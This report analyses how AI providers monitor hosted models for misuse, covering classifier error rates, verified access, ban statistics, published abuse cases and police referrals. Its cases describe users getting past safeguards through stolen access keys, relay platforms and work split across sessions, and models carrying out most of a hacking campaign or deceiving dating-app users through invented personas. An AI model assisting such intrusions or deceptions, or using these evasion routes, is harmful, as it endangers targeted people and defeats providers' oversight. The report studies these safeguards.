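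| Stage | Malicious accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision | Review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Second check with independent errors | 86 | 100 | 46% | 15 hours |
| Second check that wrongly flags 14% | 86 | 1,400 | 6% | 124 hours |

The provider would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to review one day's alerts if it used only the first check, but two if it used both. The second check also discards nine or ten of the malicious accounts that the first one caught, so 14 or 15 of the original 100 go undetected.

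This improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors. Their errors are probably correlated, because many of the harmless accounts that reach the second check would belong to virologists and security engineers, whose queries resemble attacks to any classifier. The last row of the table therefore assumes that the second check flags 14% of these harmless accounts, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged harmless security questions. Precision then falls to 6%, and the provider needs about 15 reviewers.

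Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate language model were less correlated than those of two language models, which is a reason to use different methods at each stage. However, they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is unclear how often a probe and a language model would both wrongly flag a virologist.

The figure of 100 malicious accounts is also an assumption. With 10, precision after two independent checks would be about 8%, and with 1,000 it would be about 90%. A provider could run the same system in both cases and have no reliable way to know beforehand how many malicious accounts it had.

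Anthropic's 0.05% is a rate per query, while the rate in this example is per account. If flags fell at random, someone who sent 100 queries in a day would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag that day, which is 50 times the rate in the example. In reality, most flags would fall on people who work on sensitive subjects. Reviewing every account after a single flag would overwhelm a provider's staff, so the provider has to look for repeated or especially serious flags.

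Several queries can together be strong evidence of abuse even when each is weak evidence alone. Suppose a certain type of query is three times as likely to come from a malicious account as from a harmless one. If the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 100,000, one such query raises them only to 3 to 100,000. Ten such queries, if independent, multiply the starting odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the probability to 37%. But a vaccine researcher who sends one such query will probably send nine more, so the queries are not independent and the true probability is lower.

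Low precision also explains why the penalties increase at each stage. Rerouting 10,000 harmless accounts to a slightly weaker model is an annoyance, whereas banning them would cut off more than a hundred innocent people for every malicious one. Even at 46% precision, more than half of the accounts a provider banned automatically would be harmless.

### When attack and defence look the same

These calculations assume that each account is either malicious or harmless and that a good enough classifier could tell which. But the text of a query often doesn't show whether the user means harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Requests for help with such work are dual-use, meaning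 that the same help could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose.

Harmful and legitimate requests are also hard to tell apart in cybersecurity. People who defend a system look for its flaws and often build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Google's specialists labelled some requests as attacks, such as asking how to carry out a SQL injection, a common way of breaking into databases. A student learning to protect a database might type the same words. Even a well-trained classifier couldn't tell the two requests apart from the words alone, because they differ only in who is asking and why.

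Providers therefore have to decide which errors matter most. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one approach, refusing whenever there is doubt, which is safer but can get in the way of clinicians, students and teachers. When Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. This protects the general public from needless flags, but security professionals get more of them.

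Anthropic went much further with Fable 5, which it launched in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while still refining the classifier. It then rewrote the rules that define dangerous biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for recall. As of August 2026, Fable 5 still rerouted queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

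Anthropic made a similar choice in cybersecurity. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable than its predecessor, the company kept a wide safety margin that blocks some harmless requests. The model's classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Telling users about a safeguard can make false positives more common too. Anthropic apologised for using safeguards that users could not see and made them visible, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so they must block more than hidden ones. It also invited users to appeal against mistaken flags, which would be hard to do without knowing that a safeguard had fired.

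### Adding identity to content

Verified-access programmes give providers information that the text of a query leaves out. The provider checks who a customer is and what they do, then relaxes some of its restrictions. OpenAI has separate programmes for cybersecurity and biology. The cybersecurity programme is open to organisations, which can apply for their teams, and to individuals, who can verify their own identity. The biology programme accepts only organisations, and OpenAI reviews both the institution and its intended use. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives professionals in the field access to versions of its models with looser biology safeguards.

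A user's identity can make a large difference to what a model will do. OpenAI tested Astra with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a setting for verified defenders. Daybreak Blue raised completion from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involved building a working demonstration of a security flaw, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks of the type that companies commission against their own systems. Daybreak Blue did not remove every limit. In another test of a wide range of cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

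Verification also changes the base rate. If it kept out nine in ten malicious people and admitted nearly every honest one, about one verified account in a million would be malicious. A flag from the first check in the earlier example would then be correct about 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, so the provider could reasonably allow verified users more. Moving virologists and security engineers out of the general queue would also remove many of its false alerts. But the benefit would shrink if malicious people applied in unusually large numbers, and they might, because the access would be worth more to them.

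A provider can know where someone works without knowing what they intend to do, and a thief can take over a verified account. OpenAI therefore still monitors verified users and blocks them from getting the most dangerous help. Individual members must also turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

Verification works best for people backed by an institution. A biology student without a laboratory, or a small clinic with no security staff, may have a legitimate question but no easy way to prove that it is legitimate. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and plans to admit more in phases. Until then, a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may only have the standard version of Astra, which can help find and fix flaws but will rarely build a demonstration that a flaw is real.

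## What has monitoring of hosted models caught?

Providers have banned millions of accounts and described espionage, propaganda, fraud and weapons work that they found in their own traffic. It is hard to say what share of abuse monitoring catches, because the ban totals mix trivial breaches with serious ones and no provider publishes an estimate of the abuse it misses.

### The ban counts

The longest public series comes from Anthropic, which reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic 2025). The total fell to 690,000 in the next half-year (August 2025 update), then rose to 1.45 million (January 2026 update) and to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). The last two columns of the table give reversals as a share of appeals and of bans.

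| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but abuse may not have risen as much. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists reasons as different as repeatedly violating the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. A student banned for signing up from an unsupported country to get help with algebra counts the same as someone banned for writing malware. The count may also include more kinds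 of bans than before. Both 2025 updates describe bans for breaking the usage policy, while the 2026 updates add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

One person or company can also account for many bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a person in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. A Chinese company used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

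A ban is reversed only if the user cares enough to log in with the banned account, fill in a form and persuade a reviewer, so the reversal rates are not error rates. Someone with a stock of fake accounts will usually move to the next one, and a casual user banned by mistake may switch to another chatbot. In the first half of 2026 there were only about 3.5 appeals for every hundred bans.

If everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned in that period appealed and won, it made 42,000 mistakes. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, and reviewers judged them all correctly, then 10.6% of the bans were mistakes, or about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably between the two, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than fraudsters do. It would be higher if reviewers turned down valid appeals. Some of the reversals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

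The share of appeals that led to a reversal tripled in 2026. Banning accounts on such a scale may have caught more innocent people, or reviewers may have become more lenient; the totals are consistent with either explanation.

Other providers publish less. OpenAI gives half-yearly counts of government requests and child-abuse reports on its transparency page, but no total for banned accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on how they moderate content, but nobody could use the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to work out which company bans more people, let alone which catches more abuse. OpenAI's figures cover only users in the EU and count actions, not people, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Removing an item and closing the account behind it counts as two actions, and a warning counts as a suspension.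 Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers eight months and only some features of Claude.ai. In Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025, the table of government orders for user data has columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but none for Gemini.

### Four cases

The providers' threat reports are more informative than the totals, because they describe what particular users were doing.

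The best-known case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent the next ten days tracing the operation. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities.

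Anthropic did not say what first alerted it or when the attacks began, so readers cannot calculate how long they went unnoticed. It also named no victims and published no technical traces for other defenders to check, which security researchers criticised. A Russian espionage case in the 2026 report is better corroborated. Anthropic found a group targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its attribution matches public reporting on the known group Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July 2026. This time Anthropic published indicators that others could look for.

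In OpenAI's main surveillance case, from February 2025, the company banned accounts it attributed to China that were using ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*). The tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the tool and analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. OpenAI didn't disclose how it first noticed the accounts or how long the work had gone on, but the pitches showed what the tool was for. OpenAI could not independently verify the claims in the pitches, so it is uncertain whether any security service used the tool. The ban ended ChatGPT's help with the code, though the users presumably kept what they had already written.

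OpenAI has since disclosed similar operations. In February 2026 it banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and described a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reported that another small set of accounts, probably from China, asked for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that posed as part of the American debate over new data centres. OpenAI has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

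A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to write daily material for a local radio station that secretly served Russian interests. Anthropic found the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project also independently confirmed who was involved, which makes this one of the best-corroborated cases on record. But the station was already broadcasting the material every day when Anthropic removed the account. Banning the user could not close the station, which had existed since 2017, long before Claude. Claude had prevented something worse by refusing to help name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

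The fourth case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, could become more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform normally used a service with zero data retention, so the blocked request was one of the few that Anthropic could read.

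Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention, and its developer began sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic withheld the names of the country, the institute and the scientists, and does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Withholding the names is fair to the scientists, but it prevents outsiders from checking what Anthropic reported.

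### What the bans stopped

In each of these cases the provider cut off an account. Whether that also stopped the harm depends on how early the provider acted and how much the user still needed the model.

Some users misused hosted models for weeks before they were caught. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. The hacker breached at least 14 of 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics. Press reports that Hussain cites describe another attacker using Claude Code to breach Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people. If those reports are right, monitoring did not catch one of the largest thefts of the period in time to prevent it.

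A French advertising agency set up about 70 fake news sites in mid-2025, and they had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic stopped the influence operation, in December or later. Anthropic still describes the operation as disrupted early, because hardly any real readers had found the sites. Most of the content in Anthropic's nine influence cases drew little or no genuine engagement, so banning the people behind it may have prevented little. The exceptions were mainly operations that already had a radio station, television channel or other state outlet to carry their material.

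In other cases the user no longer needed the provider by the time of the ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the agency's own machines with local models, so banning the consultant ended the design work but didn't shut down the platform. By the time Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

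In the clearest example of timely action, Anthropic banned the account behind a commercial surveillance product aimed at social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The product was still in a pilot stage when the ban came in June 2026, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets. Its features matched those in a brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023, so two independent investigations support the same description of the product. A social media company would probably have seen the product only once fake accounts began approaching people.

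### Real visibility or careless users?

Many of the people in these reports revealed who they were or what they were doing. The Bangladeshi operator named a program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." Iranian propagandists hid their location with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their employers in conversation. A user in a Chinese intelligence operation mentioned being an information security officer for the state. Anthropic writes that in biology, open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. A sceptic could conclude that monitoring mainly catches people who are careless about hiding their identity or intent.

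But carelessness does not explain every detection. The Yemeni group hid its goals, split its work across sessions so that none revealed the whole project, and got past some of Claude's refusals, but Anthropic still found it. The Russian espionage group was skilled enough to have its software rebuild itself whenever security products detected it. Both groups used the model so heavily that they left a large record, whereas someone who asked a single well-disguised question would leave a much smaller one.

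Account data can also reveal an operation whose messages look harmless. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.4 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were chatting with humans. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed the fraud. But most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access in bulk, and Anthropic often detects such networks from the reselling alone. A provider can therefore catch a fraudster this way, although it may ban the accounts without learning about the fraud.

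I think the cases show that some careful people get caught, contrary to the strongest version of the sceptic's claim. They also show that providers can see intentions and half-built tools that governments would otherwise learn about late or not at all. They cannot show that most careful people get caught, because the reports leave out anyone who went undetected.

### The missing denominator

Judging how well monitoring works would require knowing what share of all abuse it detects. Providers publish some of the abuse they detect, but the total is unknown because it includes the abuse they missed. Recall on real traffic is unknown for the same reason.

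The threat reports can't show how common misuse is, because companies choose which cases to publish and choose them to illustrate threats. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Companies also have an interest in looking vigilant, and sometimes in promoting a particular remedy. For example, Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that safe access will require identity checks and some retention of data, both of which it had already begun to introduce. These interests don't make the cases false.

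Two other figures come closer to a rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that this share came from customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The share is large, but it is a share of revenue, so one big reseller could account for more of it than thousands of petty fraudsters. It again leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to identify. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A systematic search like this is much better evidence than a set of striking cases, but it could cover only traffic that Anthropic had connected with those institutions.

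Outside discoveries offer another way to estimate what a provider misses. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. The same formula would apply to abusive operations:

estimated total = found by provider × found by outsiders ÷ found by both

If a provider found 40 operations, outside researchers found 20, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, and the provider would have missed half. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. But careless operations are easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

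No provider publishes the data for this calculation, though the 2026 report contains a hint. Anthropic found seven of its nine influence cases through its own detection or investigations. The other two came from tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI, which had seen a banned user return to its service. The set is small and hand-picked, but without the tips Anthropic might have found those two operations later or never.

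Tips also help only if someone acts on them. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users by posing as a 13-year-old girl and reporting harmful answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded to only one of the 20 reports, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test concerned the model's answers about self-harm and eating disorders, not malicious users, and a company can act on a report without replying. But an ordinary person who comes across an abusive operation is more likely to use a form like this than to know an investigator at the company.

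## When do providers tell the police, and do such reports help?

Providers deal with most abuse themselves, by refusing requests or closing accounts. They report users to the police or another authority much less often. In the US, the law requires providers to report certain sexual crimes against children once they know of them. Reporting threats of violence is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for doing so. Several of these reports have led to arrests, but it is hard to tell how many prevented an attack.

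### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's referrals to the police begin with the same automated flags and staff reviews it uses for other abuse. Reviewers can dismiss a flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer review, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It can close an account without finding such a risk, for instance because the user asked for help planning an assault, whether or not they meant it. To judge whether a user may really hurt someone, staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, rate the risk against set criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about the difficult ones.

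Two employees might each tell ChatGPT that they want to kill their manager. One adds that it has been an awful week and asks how to word a complaint. The other mentions having bought a gun and asks when the office car park empties. A classifier could reasonably flag both. A reviewer would have to read the rest of each conversation to tell them apart, and even the second employee might never act.

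The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to make such a report without waiting for a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it to disclose the messages without delay. The act does not require providers to make these reports.

OpenAI also has milder options. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI can also tell them that it has closed the teenager's account over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the company said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause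 their accounts after several such chats. Of these measures, only the parental alerts reach someone who could check whether the user has a weapon.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse

Federal law treats child sexual abuse differently. A US provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to the police. Providers do not have to search for the material. In 2024 Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and raised the maximum fine to $850,000 for a large provider's first wilful failure to report.

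OpenAI searches for child sexual abuse material. It says it sent nearly 127,000 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, with about one piece of content in each. In November it also released a tool for detecting abuse material and announced support for police investigators (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

Abuse images are easier to judge than threats. The image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise a known one by comparing its digital fingerprint, or hash, with a database. With a threat, a reviewer has to predict what the person might do later.

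### Tumbler Ridge

The case that made referrals a political issue began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a commentary by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. OpenAI closed the account, but its leaders decided against telling the authorities.

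On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia: two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted Canada's national police, the RCMP, after learning of the shooting. The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning in June 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, 2026). It also confirmed that staff had considered referring the user to police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026).

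The decision may have been correct under a literal reading of OpenAI's test. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, and few people would call a danger that far off imminent. The test suits people who are about to act and can miss those who move towards violence slowly. OpenAI also told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. This user was 17 when OpenAI closed the account.

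CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, notes that the attacker continued to use ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. A provider that bans someone it considers dangerous and tells nobody may lose track of the person without cutting off their access.

OpenAI then loosened its criteria. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI explained that a user planning violence might not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. It said it would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed but received no answer. If they changed before the shooting, OpenAI could have re-examined its earlier bans and might have found this account.

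Solomon asked the company to do that with other flagged accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him reassessments were already under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. A spokesperson did not specifically confirm that the new criteria would apply to old cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

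Nobody can be sure whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already answered several mental health calls at the household, and within the previous two years they had seized guns there that were later returned to their lawful owner. A relative told the *Globe and Mail* that they were returned about a month before the attack. If so, a report from OpenAI could have been on file when the authorities decided whether to return them. But in the days after the shooting the police did not know where the main weapon had come from, so keeping those guns might not have prevented the attack. Courts may have to consider whether a referral would have, because victims' families and the province have filed more than thirty lawsuits against OpenAI.

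### Referrals that led to arrests

In March 2026, a month after Tumbler Ridge, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean news article (박, 2026), reported that he had recorded her hobbies and the places she often went. He described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility, shooting her if she rejected him and then killing himself. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. OpenAI reviewed the messages and told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. The man pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

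He had given a target, a method and a deadline, so OpenAI would probably have referred him even under its old criteria. It is less clear whether he would have carried out the plan, since his lawyer said he owned no guns. But he had told ChatGPT that he had sent the woman photographs of guns. If that was true, he was already intimidating her, and the arrest may have helped her whatever he intended.

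Anthropic reported a Florida woman to the local police after she allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The company's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and Anthropic judged the threat credible. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence. The sheriff said she admitted to using Claude like a diary, and she apparently did not realise that Anthropic's employees could read her chats.

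Her case shows that a referral can lead to a prosecution for what someone typed, even without any attempt at an attack. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A defence lawyer might argue that someone who thinks only a machine will read her words has not threatened anyone. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff could and did read them.

In a third referral, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The FBI forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty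 and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies might show whether he was asking for a plan, writing a story or responding to something the model had suggested.

### What OpenAI's count leaves out

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or a little more than two a day. In the first half of the year, it sent the CyberTipline an average of about 300 times that many reports per quarter.

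OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals increased after Tumbler Ridge. Rijo points out that the company also did not say which countries and agencies received the reports, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the Brazilian farmer, who, according to the published account, has not been convicted.

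To judge the referrals, outsiders would need to know how many cases OpenAI's staff reviewed, what the police found in the cases they received, and how many users hurt someone after OpenAI banned them over violence but did not report them. OpenAI could learn more by comparing how many users who narrowly met its test for referral were later charged with violence, and how many who narrowly missed it were. It would need help from the police, and at 200 referrals a quarter it might take years to see a difference. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not said whether the reports will include any of these figures.

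The count also depends on how many flagged chats the staff can read. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. One woman who did the work felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also refers to "a small team" that reviews chats from users planning to harm others.

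Slow review is a serious problem when the test is whether harm is imminent. If the Florida man's messages had waited three weeks in a queue, his deadline might have passed before anyone read them. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but they would also read more private conversations. Making the classifiers more sensitive without hiring anyone would lengthen the queue, mostly with harmless chats, because dangerous users are rare.

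### Evidence from older reporting duties

Banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million such reports from banks and other financial companies in fiscal year 2023.

Estimates of the usefulness of bank reports vary widely. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their reports from 2017. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on 4%. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of the reports they received. But when the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies, about 72% said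 they had used reports filed under the bank secrecy law in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

These findings are compatible because investigators can search a database of past reports. A report that nobody follows up this year might identify a suspect's bank account three years later, so most investigators could find something useful even if most reports were useless. A report of a threat usually loses its value much faster. An old one might still matter when the authorities decide whether to return someone's guns, as it could have in Tumbler Ridge, but to have it then, they would need to keep records on many people who never hurt anyone.

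NCMEC received 36.2 million reports of child abuse in 2023 and marked about 64,000 as urgent, or fewer than one in 500. It sends many reports to police abroad. In 2024 Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC and considered 106,353 relevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. They confirmed 852 as child abuse material, classed 471 as false positives and put the rest in neither group. The council also found that the police had kept files on people they had cleared.

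Britain's Prevent programme is a closer parallel to threat referrals, because it deals with people who may not have committed a crime. Schools, hospitals and councils have a legal duty to help stop people from being drawn into terrorism, and they can refer anyone who worries them. In the year to March 2024, Prevent received 6,922 referrals in England and Wales and took on 512 people for specialist support.

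| Reports | Period | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 US financial institutions | 2017 | 4% | Median share that law enforcement followed up |
| European financial reports | Europol, 2017 | 10% | Investigated further |
| NCMEC reports to Germany | 2024 | 52% | Relevant to a crime |
| NCMEC reports to Ireland | 2020 | 20% | Confirmed as child abuse material |
| Prevent referrals, England and Wales | Year to March 2024 | 7% | Taken on for specialist support |

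These systems can't be ranked against each other because their measures are too different. In Germany, about half of the reports about images were irrelevant to any crime, even though the evidence in such reports is in the file itself. Reports based on predicted behaviour are unlikely to be relevant more often unless the provider selects them very carefully.

A correct report can also fail to prevent violence. Between 2019 and 2021, the Prevent programme received three referrals about a teenager who later murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. An official review concluded that the programme had closed his case too soon, so a fourth referral might have made no difference.

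### Why penalties for missed reports produce too many

A US bank risks very little by filing an unnecessary report, because the law protects it from lawsuits over what it discloses. Missing real money laundering, however, can be very expensive. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after pleading guilty to charges that it failed to maintain adequate controls against money laundering. Banks therefore have a strong incentive to file reports mainly to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive reporting.

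A fine for failing to report threats could affect AI providers in the same way. A provider that considered only its own costs would report a user whenever:

probability that the threat is real > cost of reporting ÷ penalty for missing a real threat

Suppose a report takes $100 of staff time and the penalty for missing a real threat is $1 million. The provider would report anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and almost everyone near that threshold would be harmless. If the provider also had to pay $10,000 for each mistaken report, it would report only people with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

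The extra reports can lead the police to reach fewer dangerous people. Suppose the police can properly investigate 1,000 reports a year. A careful provider sends them 800, of which 400 concern dangerous people, and they investigate every one. After a new law introduces heavy fines, the provider sends 80,000 reports, of which 600 concern dangerous people. If the police chose 1,000 at random, they would expect to reach seven or eight of the 600. Even if they were twenty times better than chance at choosing, they would reach about 150, compared with 400 before the law.

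The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem for banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. He found that raising fines can reduce the information investigators get, because they can no longer identify the important reports. One of his remedies is to charge banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones.

Sorting reports by urgency would help, but experience with the CyberTipline suggests that this is difficult. Researchers at Stanford, including Pfefferkorn, interviewed police officers and technology company staff about it in 2024. They found that officers often could not tell which reports would lead them to someone abusing a child, partly because companies supplied too little information. An image shared as a tasteless joke could look much like one from an active abuser. An estimated 5% to 8% of US reports led to an arrest.

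### Should the law require reports of threats?

Supporters of a legal duty to report can point out that a company now decides alone whether to warn anyone about a danger that perhaps nobody else can see. According to Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canada's justice minister said after Tumbler Ridge that the government would step in if OpenAI did not make changes. A law could apply one test to every provider, so that users could not avoid scrutiny by choosing a company that never calls the police. It could also require providers to record their decisions and let an auditor check them.

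Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes such a duty on hosting services, which store information for their users. If a service learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the authorities. Suspicion is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", so the article could require reports that the company would not otherwise make. However, it is debatable which parts of a chatbot count as hosting.

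In 2015, the US Senate's intelligence committee approved a bill with a narrower duty, which would have required online services to report terrorist activity. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the bill until its sponsors removed the requirement. He argued that companies were poorly placed to judge what counted as terrorist activity, and that they might avoid looking for it so they would have nothing to report. An AI provider could do the same by reviewing fewer chats or deleting them sooner. Congress could respond by ordering providers to search, but US courts might then treat those providers as government agents, whose searches generally need a warrant.

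Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues for more transparency instead of police reporting. Publishing the criteria and the results would expose a company that ignored obvious dangers, without giving it a reason to report everyone. But the public would usually learn about a bad decision only after someone had acted on a threat.

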